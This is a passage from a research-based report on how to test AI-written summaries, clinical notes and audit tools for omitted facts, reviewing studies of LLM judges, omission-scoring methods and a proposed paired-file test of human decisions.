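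After release, the firms mostly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. They did "no formal monitoring" to quantify how the tools affected audit quality. One firm compared usage with targets. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* implies that this firm had measures of the tools' contribution to quality, but the FRC describes only targets for usage.

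Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, replied in Accountancy Age that assessing AI's effect on audit quality is "a subjective matter". She said KPMG carefully monitored the adoption of all its tools with a range of indicators, aimed to give every auditor AI for every engagement, and was close to that target. Her reply doesn't answer the FRC's criticism, because the FRC had found that firms already measured adoption, and KPMG would meet its target even if every auditor used a tool that left out legal claims.

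She is right that audit quality is hard to measure. A poor audit of a healthy company may never cause trouble, and a company can collapse after a good one. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* relies on inspections of individual audits and on the maturity of firms' quality-management systems, and both require judgment. Checking whether a summary of board minutes mentions a £4 million claim is much easier. A firm could do this for a few hundred sets of minutes without settling how to measure audit quality.

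The review is also dated. It rests mainly on what the firms told the FRC in 2024, when they used generative AI for aids such as chatbots but not in the tools under review. Accountancy Age reported in an article on the review that Deloitte was using AI to help review board minutes, but gave no results. The examples in the FRC's 2026 guidance are hypothetical, so it contains no measured error rates, and ICAEW's article on the guidance includes none.

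The closest evidence is an experiment by Lee and colleagues on American quarterly filings, in which reading a summary instead of the full text often changed a model's judgment of the company's outlook. The readers were not auditors, and the summaries were far shorter than an audit firm would probably want. A firm that followed the FRC's board-minutes example would have better evidence, because it would have checked the tool's output for omissions on minutes from many companies before certifying it. Under the guidance, the firm keeps records of this centrally but doesn't have to publish them.

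## Whether automated judges notice what is missing

Software can write notes and summaries far faster than experts can check them against the source records, so developers and institutions increasingly use LLM judges instead. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an August 2026 study by the Composo team behind the census of commercial scribes, put the cost of a simple judge at about half a cent per clinical note, or about $500 for 100,000 notes.

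Judges also agree well with people on some tasks. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers 85% of the time. But someone can choose the better of two answers without noticing what both lack.

### Notes with one known fault

To test whether a judge can find an omission, researchers need notes that are known to lack a particular fact. They usually identify missing facts by comparing a note with a reference note that a clinician wrote about the same consultation. The Composo team compared 98 of these reference notes, from two public collections, with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The British notes averaged 10.7 and the American ones 7.1. Of the 1,030 discrepancies of any size in the British notes, 574 were missing facts. Others turned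 a doctor's guess into a certainty, as when a doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

These counts don't prove that the clinicians wrote bad notes, since a good note leaves out much of the conversation. But an answer key with gaps can't reveal an omission that the AI's note shares with the clinician's. The team therefore built its key from the transcripts:

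1. A language model listed the facts a complete note should contain, with a quotation to support each one. It did not see any note.
2. Other model calls checked the list for unsupported facts, trivia, important gaps and information that could not have come from the transcript.
3. The team used the list to repair the clinician's note, which became the "clean twin".
4. In a copy of the clean twin, they removed one fact, or added or altered one.
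5. For each removal, models from different developers checked that the fact had gone and that the note still read naturally.

To test the first step, the team ran it on consultations they had invented, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts their human authors had listed. Removing facts was harder. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, 55 failed the final check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note had become unnatural. Clinical notes are repetitive, and about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, so the team also made pairs in which they deliberately left some trace of the fact.

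The finished set has 500 pairs, 298 with a removed fact and 202 with added or altered content. The main results use 495 of them. Every removed fact counts as an omission in the study, although a reader might not need every one. Models graded 151 of the 293 removed facts in the main results as critical, 103 as supporting and 39 as peripheral.

### Close to a coin flip

The team tested eight judge designs, all using the same model from the GPT family. The designs combine three choices:

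- The judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether the note is complete.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- The team asks it once, or asks eight times and combines the answers.

The main measure is paired discrimination, which shows how often the judge prefers the clean twin:

paired discrimination = (pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the pairs with equal scores) ÷ all pairs

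The best design scored the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%. With ties counted as half, its result was 0.43 + 0.205, or about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

On added or altered content, the eight designs ranged from 0.79 to 0.94. On omissions, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Three of the designs show the pattern:

| What the judge checks and how | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission that it flags | Clean notes that it flags |
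|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns matter more in practice because a hospital has only one version of each note and can't compare it with a clean one. A judge that flags 42% of the flawed notes is of little use if it also flags 32% of the clean ones. None of the eight designs reliably separated the two groups at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less, the team's limit for practical use.

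The team gave these judges no room to reason before answering, to match typical budgets. With a reasoning budget, one design's score on a subset of the omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. The choice of model matters too. A judge from the Gemini family showed the same gap between additions and omissions, but with one of the designs it detected about 20% of the flawed notes while flagging fewer than 4% of the clean ones. A hospital that pays for a stronger judge may therefore get better results than those in the table. It should still expect the judge to be much better at finding false statements than omissions, since the reasoning budget seemed to improve both.

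### A gap gives the judge nothing to look up

The same weakness appears in much simpler tasks. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. For example, a model shown 117, 121, 125, 129 and then 117, 125, 129 should answer 121. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

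The researchers also inserted lines from Harry Potter books into the poems and code and asked three of the models to find them. Those models scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. When they had to find missing lines instead, they scored between 30% and 74% on the poems and between 29% and 36% on the code. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem even to a reader who has never seen the original. Inserting other lines of verse would have been a fairer test.

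Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the attention mechanism in transformers, the type of neural network behind these models. As the model processes each piece of text, attention compares it with a "key" for every piece available to it, and takes most of its information from the best matches. A deleted line has no key, so attention has nothing to match.

A test of this idea put a marker in the copy wherever a line was missing. Scores rose by an average of 35.7% relative to the scores without markers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed the models where to look and how many lines to find, which would help a person too. Markers are also no use to someone checking a clinical note, who would have to know where the gap was before marking it.

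The models tested in *AbsenceBench* are old, and a short computer program can solve the task perfectly. Fu and colleagues warn that a high score from a later model would not show that it can handle omissions in general. In a real summary, the tester has to check whether the meaning is missing, since it may survive in different words.

More recent evidence suggests that using a more capable model helps less than it seems to. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review lists of acceptable answers, some with a wrong answer added and others with a right one missing. Small models caught the wrong answers six to seven times as often as the missing ones. A frontier model seemed to catch the two at much closer rates, but it also tended to propose additions to complete lists, and its success at finding missing answers could not be distinguished from that tendency.

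Human reviewers may not have this blind spot. In a separate study by Biro's team, physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that contained planted errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, about the same as for objective errors. Biro and colleagues suspected, when writing about scribes, that omissions are the hardest errors for clinicians to catch, and this result counts somewhat against that. But a physician editing a message can use general knowledge to work out what a patient in that situation needs to know. That knowledge wouldn't reveal that a scribe's note had left out an allergy the patient mentioned an hour earlier.

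### The right verdict for the wrong reason

An automated judge can also label an answer incomplete without identifying what is missing. DeLucia and colleagues asked three models to judge chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions. The models had no transcript to consult, so they had to determine for themselves what a safe answer would include.

They measured performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge gives two incomplete answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two complete answers 0.5 and 0.2. The incomplete answer scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5. Unlike paired discrimination,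 which compares each flawed item only with its own twin, AUROC compares it with every sound item.

The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. Adding examples to the prompt made the judges flag more answers but didn't reliably help them tell incomplete answers from complete ones. On one set of questions, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 for Llama 3.3 and fell from 0.64 to 0.58 for GPT-5 Mini.

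When an automated judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in 24.6% of cases and had nothing in common in 30.2%. One answer concerned lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning about dropping weights on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Software that revised the answer to satisfy the judge would have added that advice but not the clinician's warning.

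DeLucia and colleagues used models for some of their measurements. GPT-5 Mini decided whether the reasons matched, and for one of the two sets of questions, GPT-4.1 had applied the clinicians' criteria to the answers. The exact percentages are uncertain as a result. Even so, a tester who only counts how often a judge and an expert agree on the verdict will overestimate how many omissions the judge has found.

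### Rewording, voting and searching for a better prompt

The Composo team found that telling one of the judges it tested to look for omissions helped only slightly. The judge came from the company's own product, and its prompt included the words "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6% of the flawed notes, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of the clean ones, and its paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

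Asking the judge eight times instead of once raised paired discrimination by 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the design. Repetition can cancel out random mistakes, but it doesn't help if the judge consistently overlooks an omission, such as a missing allergy.

The team also tried to optimise prompts automatically with a method called GEPA. A language model reads an account of a prompt's mistakes and rewrites the prompt, and the program keeps the new version if it scores better. For the best of the eight designs, the winning rewrite improved paired discrimination by 0.004 on consultations the optimiser had not seen, but the score could vary by about 0.06 from run to run. Another rewrite, for a different kind of judge, scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on the 47 held back for the final test. Anyone who optimises a judge's prompt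 without such a test could easily mistake a chance gain for a real improvement.

### Checking one fact at a time

Replacing "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" did help. The judge first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note, so an omission shows up as a specific fact it can't find.

Giving the judge a list of facts accounts for only about a third of the improvement. On the same held-back notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. A judge with the list in its prompt that still gave one overall score reached 0.634, and one that had to give a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786.

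Averaging those verdicts can hide a missing fact. A note that should contain 38 facts and lacks one still scores 97%. The team got better results by flagging a note if any critical fact was absent. With false alarms held at 2.1%, this rule detected 20.6% of the flawed notes, while the average detected only 7.6% from the same verdicts. The weighted recall score for the neighbour's statement has the same defect as the average.

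Two methods based on this approach worked well enough to compare. One is a pipeline of separate steps, and the other is a single prompt from an earlier GEPA search that instructs the judge to list the facts and then check them. The prompt looked almost useless at first because the judge had no reasoning budget to carry out the instructions. With one, it detected more flawed notes than any other method the team considered usable.

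| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| When it flags a note | A critical fact is absent | The score is below 10 out of 10 |
| Flawed notes detected | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A number |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

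Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 notes, and 150 of them have an omission, roughly the share in the census. At these rates, the pipeline would correctly flag 37 notes and wrongly flag 23. The single prompt would correctly flag 55 and wrongly flag 53. Both would miss most of the 150. Reviewers could check the pipeline's warnings quickly because each one includes the missing fact, but to check the single prompt's warnings they would have to reread the whole transcript.

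Adjusting the thresholds doesn't achieve both high detection and few false alarms. When the pipeline flagged missing supporting facts as well as missing critical ones, it detected 59.0% of the flawed notes but also flagged 35.7% of the clean ones, because good notes often leave supporting facts out.

The pipeline also needs another judge to catch false statements. It checks for a list of facts, and an invented examination doesn't remove any of them, so the check won't flag it. The single prompt did not have this weakness. Its paired discrimination on added or altered content was 0.978.

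### How far to trust the improvement

The pipeline extracts facts from a transcript and looks for them in a note, much as the benchmark did, so its success could partly reflect that resemblance. The team's best evidence against this is that a cruder method, with its own prompts and a different model to extract the facts, scored about as well on the same pairs. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from which, and the physician agreed with the pipeline every time. But that physician was the study's lead author, and the pipeline is Composo's own design. No independent clinicians have labelled the omissions.

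Real notes were harder to judge. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in the census, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified fault.

| | Flawed notes detected | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt with a new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |
| Best of the eight designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |

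The census used a strict standard and probably missed some omissions, so some apparent false alarms may be real omissions. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it identified the same missing fact about three-quarters of the time. With its new threshold, the single prompt detected only slightly more omissions than the ordinary judge, but it raised about half as many false alarms. A hospital that adopted either method would have to set the threshold using its own notes, and would need people to check which of those notes were complete.

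### The fact that survives in the wrong place

Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact disappears but a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note. In one example, the examination section no longer records an important finding, but the doctor's impression still mentions it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four, about as often as it flagged clean notes.

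Whether these are omissions is debatable. A doctor who reads the whole note will find the fact, but one who looks only at the examination section will get the wrong idea. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so many hurried readers could miss it.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* proposes checking each section of the note separately, so that a fact in the wrong place counts as misplaced. Nobody has tested this yet. It would require someone to decide where each fact belongs, and clinicians may reasonably disagree about whether a symptom should appear in the history, the assessment or both.

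### Changing the source instead

COVERAGE-TRACE, a method from Karkehabadi and colleagues, relies on a summary becoming less likely when a fact it contains is changed in the source, so the method does not need to query a judge.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. The method feeds the model the source and then the finished summary, one token at a time, and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a summary of T tokens, the average log-likelihood is:

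L(summary | source) = (1 ÷ T) × the sum of log p(token | source and earlier tokens)

The method calculates this for the original source and for the altered one, and takes the difference:

fall = L(summary | original source) − L(summary | altered source)

omission score = −fall

Suppose a tester changes the neighbour's statement so that Cole was in her kitchen from 6 to 7 p.m. instead of 9 to 10. The numbers here are invented:

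| | Original statement | Altered statement | Fall | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A, without the alibi | −1.10 | −1.11 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Summary B, with the alibi | −1.20 | −1.28 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

Summary A correctly has the higher omission score. A fall of 0.08 means the model assigned each token of summary B a probability about 8% lower on average. The result can depend on which replacement the tester chooses, so the full method averages the falls from up to three replacements.

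Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a particular fact, and the other omitted it or made it vaguer. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825 across four small open models, while the best method that looked only at the text, without altering the source, reached 0.640. When the researchers instead altered a fact taken from a different example, the AUROC dropped almost to chance, so the method responds to the chosen fact and not just to any disturbance in the source.

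But the method also responds to wording. In one case, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source correctly distinguished the two summaries. Changing it to "straightforward", a near-synonym, should have affected both about equally, yet it made the summary without the fact look more dependent on it. To measure this effect, the researchers subtracted the fall caused by a paraphrase from the fall caused by a real change of fact. The AUROC then dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624. The closest comparison is the 0.713 to 0.779 the method achieved with a single replacement, because the adjustment did not use the averaged version. Either way, much of the signal seems to come from summaries repeating the source's exact words.

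The test also leaves some practical questions open. The models saw at most 3,500 characters of each source, about a page and a half, while an asylum interview can run to 50 pages. Many of the omissions were losses of precision, such as "a large share" in place of "nearly three quarters", so the results are less informative about facts that are left out entirely. The method needs the probability of every token, which some commercial models don't provide.

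Sensitivity to wording is probably the most serious problem for clinical notes, because AI scribes routinely translate what patients say into medical language. If a patient reports feeling sick but not vomiting, the note might record "nausea without emesis", which keeps the meaning but shares almost no words with the transcript. COVERAGE-TRACE could score that note about the same as one that left the symptom out.

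## Building a test around the decision

Before testers can check a summary for material facts, someone has to list them, and opinions about what belongs on the list vary widely. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two leading language models graded the same clinical details by importance. Their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, a pair of models reached 0.662. The second run used different models and more details, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement, and whoever writes a rubric still decides what matters.

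### Facts that bear on a diagnosis

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, judge a fact by its bearing on the diagnosis. Their method covers the part of a clinical note that records what the patient reports, and GPT-4 carries out every step:

1. It lists the facts in the conversation.
2. It marks each fact that the note leaves out, even in part. A note with "pain" where the patient said "severe pain" has an omission.
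3. It reads the conversation and proposes up to ten possible diagnoses.
4. It rates each fact as critical, important or other in light of those diagnoses. Omitting the fact costs 1, 0.5 or 0.1 points.
5. It groups the facts for or against each diagnosis that point to the same process in the body. Omitting a fact from a group of n costs 1/n points.

Each omitted fact takes the highest of its penalties, and the note's score is their sum:

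score = sum over omitted facts of max(importance penalty, 1/n for each group containing the fact)

The grouping protects unusual clues. Fever, chills and headache may all point to inflammation, so a doctor can do without one of them. But if eating iceberg lettuce is the only clue pointing to a *Listeria* infection, omitting it lowers the score by a full point, even when GPT-4 rates *Listeria* as unlikely.

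In one example, a 49-year-old woman complains of fatigue and dizziness, and the note omits five facts. The penalty is 1 point for omitting her low haemoglobin, 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function, and 0.1 each for a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness, for a total of 1.8. The trip could become critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease.

Three doctors checked 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 on whether the note had omitted the fact in 80% of cases, and on the fact's importance in 89.3%. The agreement on importance is probably weaker evidence, because the doctors saw suggested answers to every question except whether the note included the fact, according to the paper's appendix. GPT-4 was also one of the eight models whose notes it judged, and it scored highest.

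Doctors also use notes for more than diagnosis. A penicillin allergy does little to explain fatigue, so a note that omits it could lose 0.1 points, the same as for the cheeseburgers, even though the next doctor might then prescribe penicillin.

### What clinicians included in the past

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use to learn which sentences in a patient's notes are important. GPT-5-mini labeled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions by whether the clinician's summary reflected it, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels. For a new admission, the smaller model ranks all the sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI's summary covers the top 100. Reviewers receive any of those sentences that the summary misses.

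Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 AI summaries, without knowing which system had proposed them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR, compared with 3.32 from a system in which a language model rated importance. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% of OmitEHR's candidates and 6.8% of the other system's. Each check cost between 3 and 13 cents.

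This is good evidence that OmitEHR finds real omissions, but not that it finds most of them. Measuring recall would have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission, which Lin and colleagues did not have the resources to do. The top 100 sentences included only 52% of those that the labels marked as reflected in the clinician's summary. Some of the rest probably repeated information already in the top 100, since hospital notes are repetitive. The labels are also rough. GPT-5-mini's weighted kappa with two clinicians was 0.41 and 0.45, compared with 0.65 between the clinicians themselves.

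Learning from past summaries can also preserve bad habits. If doctors at a hospital rarely recorded that a patient had nobody at home to help, the model would learn to rank that fact low, so its absence from an AI summary would go unreported. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not capture everything important. A fact that matters in only one admission out of thousands is hard to learn from examples.

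### Experts with a rating scale

Doctors can also judge each summary themselves. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes PDSQI-9, a form for rating a summary on nine qualities. A panel of nine doctors, software developers and other specialists agreed on the form over three rounds.

One of the nine items, "Thorough", scores a summary on what it omits. A summary gets a 5 if it omits nothing relevant, a 3 if it omits one fact that could directly affect the patient's care, and a 1 if it omits more than one. Which facts count depends on who will read the summary. If a consultant recommends a bone scan, the family doctor needs to know because someone has to order it. If the consultant has already ordered the scan, the information is useful to the family doctor but doesn't require action.

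Seven doctors completed 779 evaluations, which typically took about ten minutes each, including reading the source notes. Their ratings were consistent overall, but agreement on "Thorough" was only 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. As the source notes got longer, scores for thoroughness fell and the doctors disagreed more. That is a drawback because long records most need summarizing.

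A serious omission has its own line on the form, but averaging the items would hide it. Eight of the nine items use a scale from 1 to 5. A summary that scored 3 for thoroughness and 5 on the other seven would average 4.75.

### Facts that should count as pass or fail

Averages cause the same problem in more sophisticated methods. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin et al., 2026) describes software that highlights source sentences a medical summary seems to have wrongly left out. Users set a limit, such as 15%, on the share of omissions the software fails to highlight, averaged across documents. Documents with no omissions count as zero. Suppose 85 of 100 summaries are complete and each of the other 15 lacks one important fact. Software that highlighted none of the 15 missing facts would still average 15% and meet the limit.

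The actual software did much better than that, finding about 90% of the omissions in each of five datasets. But the limit does not guarantee anything about any particular patient, as Bedi and colleagues state. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that lets users set both the share of important content a summary should keep and an error rate. This is closer to what an institution needs, but a summary could still keep 90% of the important sentences and omit the one that contains the alibi.

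Some facts should therefore be pass or fail. An output that omits one of them should fail, because no number of other facts makes up for the omission. Likely candidates are an allergy to a drug the patient may need, an alibi, and the reason an asylum claimant can't move to another city.

This standard is much harder to meet than a high average. If software keeps each essential fact 98% of the time, each record has ten such facts, and the losses are independent, all ten will survive in about 82% of outputs (0.98^10), and nearly one in five will fail. The list of essential facts has to be short, or almost every output will fail and people will stop paying attention to the result. A general list also won't be enough, as the Continental case showed, so someone who has read the file needs to be able to add to it.

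### Whether a summary still supports the prediction

Another approach is to use the summary for its intended task and measure performance on that task. *DistillNote* (Boll, Boll and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to predict whether a patient had heart failure, some from full hospital admission notes and others from AI summaries of them. It then compared the models' AUROC, which here measures how well a model ranks patients with heart failure above those without it.

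| What the models read | Average length in words | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.938 |
| Summary written in one step | 262 | 0.927 |
| Four one-sentence summaries by topic | 195 | 0.921 |
| Those four condensed into one | 87 | 0.900 |

The best model scored 0.94 on the full notes and 0.92 on the shortest summaries. The abstract describes the shortest summaries as about 20 times smaller than the notes, but by the paper's word counts they were a little under five times shorter. A language model graded all the summaries and gave the shortest ones the best scores for avoiding made-up facts, though they lost the most predictive value.

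A small fall in AUROC can hide serious failures. The test set included about 2,130 patients with heart failure. If a summary lost the decisive fact about one of them, and that patient dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUROC would fall by 1/2,130, or about 0.0005. Twenty such patients would lower it by less than 0.01.

Heart failure is also a fairly easy test, because a note usually contains several clues to it, such as swollen legs, breathlessness and certain drugs. A summary can drop one clue and keep the rest, but an alibi may appear only once, so a single omission could remove it entirely.

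Models can react differently from people to the same text. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 medical students and four language models what patients in a set of written cases should do. Some readers saw the original description, and others saw GPT-4's summary of a simulated interview with the patient. With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often, and recommended tests, referrals and other resources about 20% less often. The models' recommendations hardly changed on average.

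The study doesn't establish which recommendations were right. It also doesn't show whether the summaries dropped facts or only sounded milder, and the models are now old. But a developer who had tested the summaries only on those models would have missed a large change in what people decided.

### A worked example with paired files

A more direct test changes one fact in the source record and measures how much of that change's effect on human decisions remains when people read the summary instead of the record. The numbers in the following example are invented.

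A prosecution service wants to test software that summarizes case files. The service takes 200 closed cases in which one exculpatory fact was important, and makes a second version of each file without that fact. The software summarizes all 400 files. Prosecutors who don't know the cases then decide whether to charge the suspect. Each prosecutor sees only one version of a case, either as a full file or as a summary.

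| What the prosecutors read | Charged without the exculpatory fact | Charged with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Summary | 80% | 35% | 45 points |

The fact changes the decision in 60% of pairs when prosecutors read the full file and in 45% when they read the summary.

surviving effect = effect with the summary ÷ effect with the full file = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

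Two prosecutors may disagree about the same file, but comparing charging rates removes most of the effect of such disagreement. If some prosecutors are harsher than others and the service assigns files at random, their harshness raises all four rates about equally and cancels out in the subtraction.

The 75% is an estimate from one reading of each version, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The ratio is even less certain when a fact has little effect in the full file, because it is then one small number divided by another.

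The service would also have to read the summaries to find out why the average fell a quarter short. The software may have left the fact out of 50 summaries and reported it perfectly in the other 150. Or it may have mentioned the fact in all 200 but in a weak form, such as "a neighbour gave an account of the suspect's movements". The first fault is omission and the second is distortion, and a developer would fix them differently. Under a pass-or-fail rule, the 50 summaries without the fact would fail regardless of the average.

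The surviving effect can also exceed 100%, because a prosecutor working through 300 pages may overlook an alibi that a good summary puts in its first line. Decisions made from the full file are therefore a benchmark but may be wrong, so the service should look at the actual charging rates as well as the ratio.

### The files and the readers

The outputs must reach the test readers unscreened, unlike the summaries in the asylum pilot. With closed cases, the prosecution service can safely let people read the software's worst summaries. It should also have the software summarize each file several times, because a language model may include a fact in one run and omit it in the next.

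The readers shouldn't know which fact is under test or whether their version contains it. A prosecutor who knows the study concerns alibis will look for one. No reader should see two versions of the same case, a precaution Gourabathina and colleagues took with their students. The readers should also have about as much time as they would have at work.

The test needs facts that are rare but decisive. A random sample of documents, as in an elusion test, will seldom include one, so the testers have to choose them deliberately. They should include some that are in awkward places or worded indirectly, like the owner's text message asking Cole to come by at 9.30. Removing a fact from a real file is safer than adding an invented one, which may stand out. The testers have to remove every mention of the fact, because if the alibi survives in an officer's notebook, the two versions of the file hardly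 differ.

Some pairs should differ only in a detail that doesn't matter, such as whether it had rained. If the charging rates also differ within these pairs, something other than the chosen fact is affecting the summaries or the readers.

### Clinical notes, transcripts and audit summaries

The same design works for other outputs, with different decisions and different benchmarks.

| Output | Difference between the two versions | What the readers decide | Benchmark |
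|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | The patient does or doesn't report a penicillin allergy | What to prescribe | Clinicians who hear the consultation |
| Interview transcript | The same answer, with or without a six-second silence before it | Whether the questioning was oppressive | People who hear the interview |
| Summary of board minutes | The minutes do or don't mention a £4 million claim | Which risks to investigate | Auditors who read the full minutes |

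For the clinical note, actors can perform each consultation twice, with one answer changed. Testers should give readers the scribe's first draft in some cases and the version a clinician has edited and signed in others. Comparing the results would show how much of the lost information the clinician's review restores. The test should cover more than one decision, because a note that supports safe prescribing may still omit the advice to stay off work.

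If an interview transcript doesn't mark silences, its two versions are identical on paper, so the surviving effect is zero and there is no need to test it on readers. If the transcript does mark the silence, readers may react to it more strongly than listeners, as they did to marked short pauses in the Aston experiments. A surviving effect of 150% would be a fault, because the aim is for readers to judge the interview as listeners do. Asking whether the suspect is honest would give a bad benchmark, because listeners are poor judges of lying.

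An auditor is supposed to read the minutes as well as the summary. A firm needs to know how well both the tool and the audit procedure work, and it can test the tool by giving auditors only the summary and the procedure by giving them the minutes too. The second test could reveal, for example, that auditors who start with the summary overlook a claim they would have noticed in the minutes alone.

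Lee and colleagues show why this kind of test needs a baseline. In their experiments on company disclosures, a model's judgment of the outlook changed in 24.9% of cases when it read a summary of the earnings call instead of the full transcript, but it also changed in 5.7% of cases when the model reread the full transcript. Auditors reading the same minutes would also disagree with one another, probably more than 5.7% of the time. A firm should have several auditors read the same minutes to measure that disagreement, so that it doesn't attribute every difference to the summary.

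### Cost and length

Tests of human decisions take a lot of time. In the example, prosecutors make 800 decisions, half from the full file and half from a summary. If a full file takes two hours and a summary takes 15 minutes, the test takes 900 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

The service can get much of this information with less work. The testers already know which fact they removed, so someone can look for it in the 200 summaries that should contain it. That takes minutes per summary and catches complete omissions. LLM judges are weak at noticing omissions unprompted but do better when asked about a named fact, so they could do some of this checking. The service would then need prosecutors mainly to find out what happens when a summary mentions the fact badly. It could run the full test before adopting the software and again after a major change, and use a check that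 takes less work, such as OmitEHR's, in between.

A developer could pass any test for missing facts by copying the whole file into the output. CARE has a version of this problem. To stay within its limit, it highlighted between 62% and 72% of the source sentences in the three sets of long documents. Reading that much may save a doctor little time over reading the full record. Highlighting can still help on balance. In a preliminary study with 75 reviews, the share of omissions caught by either the clinicians or the software rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer, although the clinicians' own detection rate reached only 60.3%.

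A decision test with a realistic time limit discourages padding, because facts that readers don't reach can't affect their decisions. Extra length may not help much either. When Lee and colleagues varied their summaries from 5 to 40 bullet points, the longer ones shifted the model's judgment less but still changed its decision much more often than rereading did. Telling the summarizer to keep the caveats and comparisons around each point worked better. This reduced the share of changed decisions for quarterly filings by roughly a third, to 21.2%, with summaries of about the same length.

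### When users want different things

A test built around a decision favours whoever makes that decision. Prosecutors and defence lawyers read the same police file for opposite purposes, so a summary could serve one side much better than the other. The prosecution service can check for this by adding pairs of files that differ in an incriminating fact. If the summaries preserve 95% of the effect of incriminating facts but only 75% of the effect of exculpatory ones, they favour the prosecution, even if every sentence is true. The service should report the two figures separately because the 85% average would hide the slant.

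A clinical note has to support both care and billing, and adding everything the payer might ask for makes the plan harder for the next doctor to find. Two documents made from the same recording might serve both purposes better than one, but then someone has to check each document, and a contradiction between them could cause trouble in court.

Testing can measure these conflicts but can't determine whose needs should come first. MED-OMIT prioritises the diagnosing doctor's needs, and OmitEHR prioritises whatever past clinicians thought worth recording. An institution can at least make this choice openly. For a police file, it could let defence lawyers as well as prosecutors nominate the pass-or-fail facts, and publish a list of the uses it tested the software for. For asylum summaries, claimants' lawyers could also nominate these facts.

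### Training to the test

Developers will try to improve their scores, and software improves when it learns to keep alibis and allergies because the test contains them. But it may learn only the test's examples. A summarizer tuned to look for the word "allergy" may keep every allergy in the test and still miss "the last time I took that, my throat closed up".

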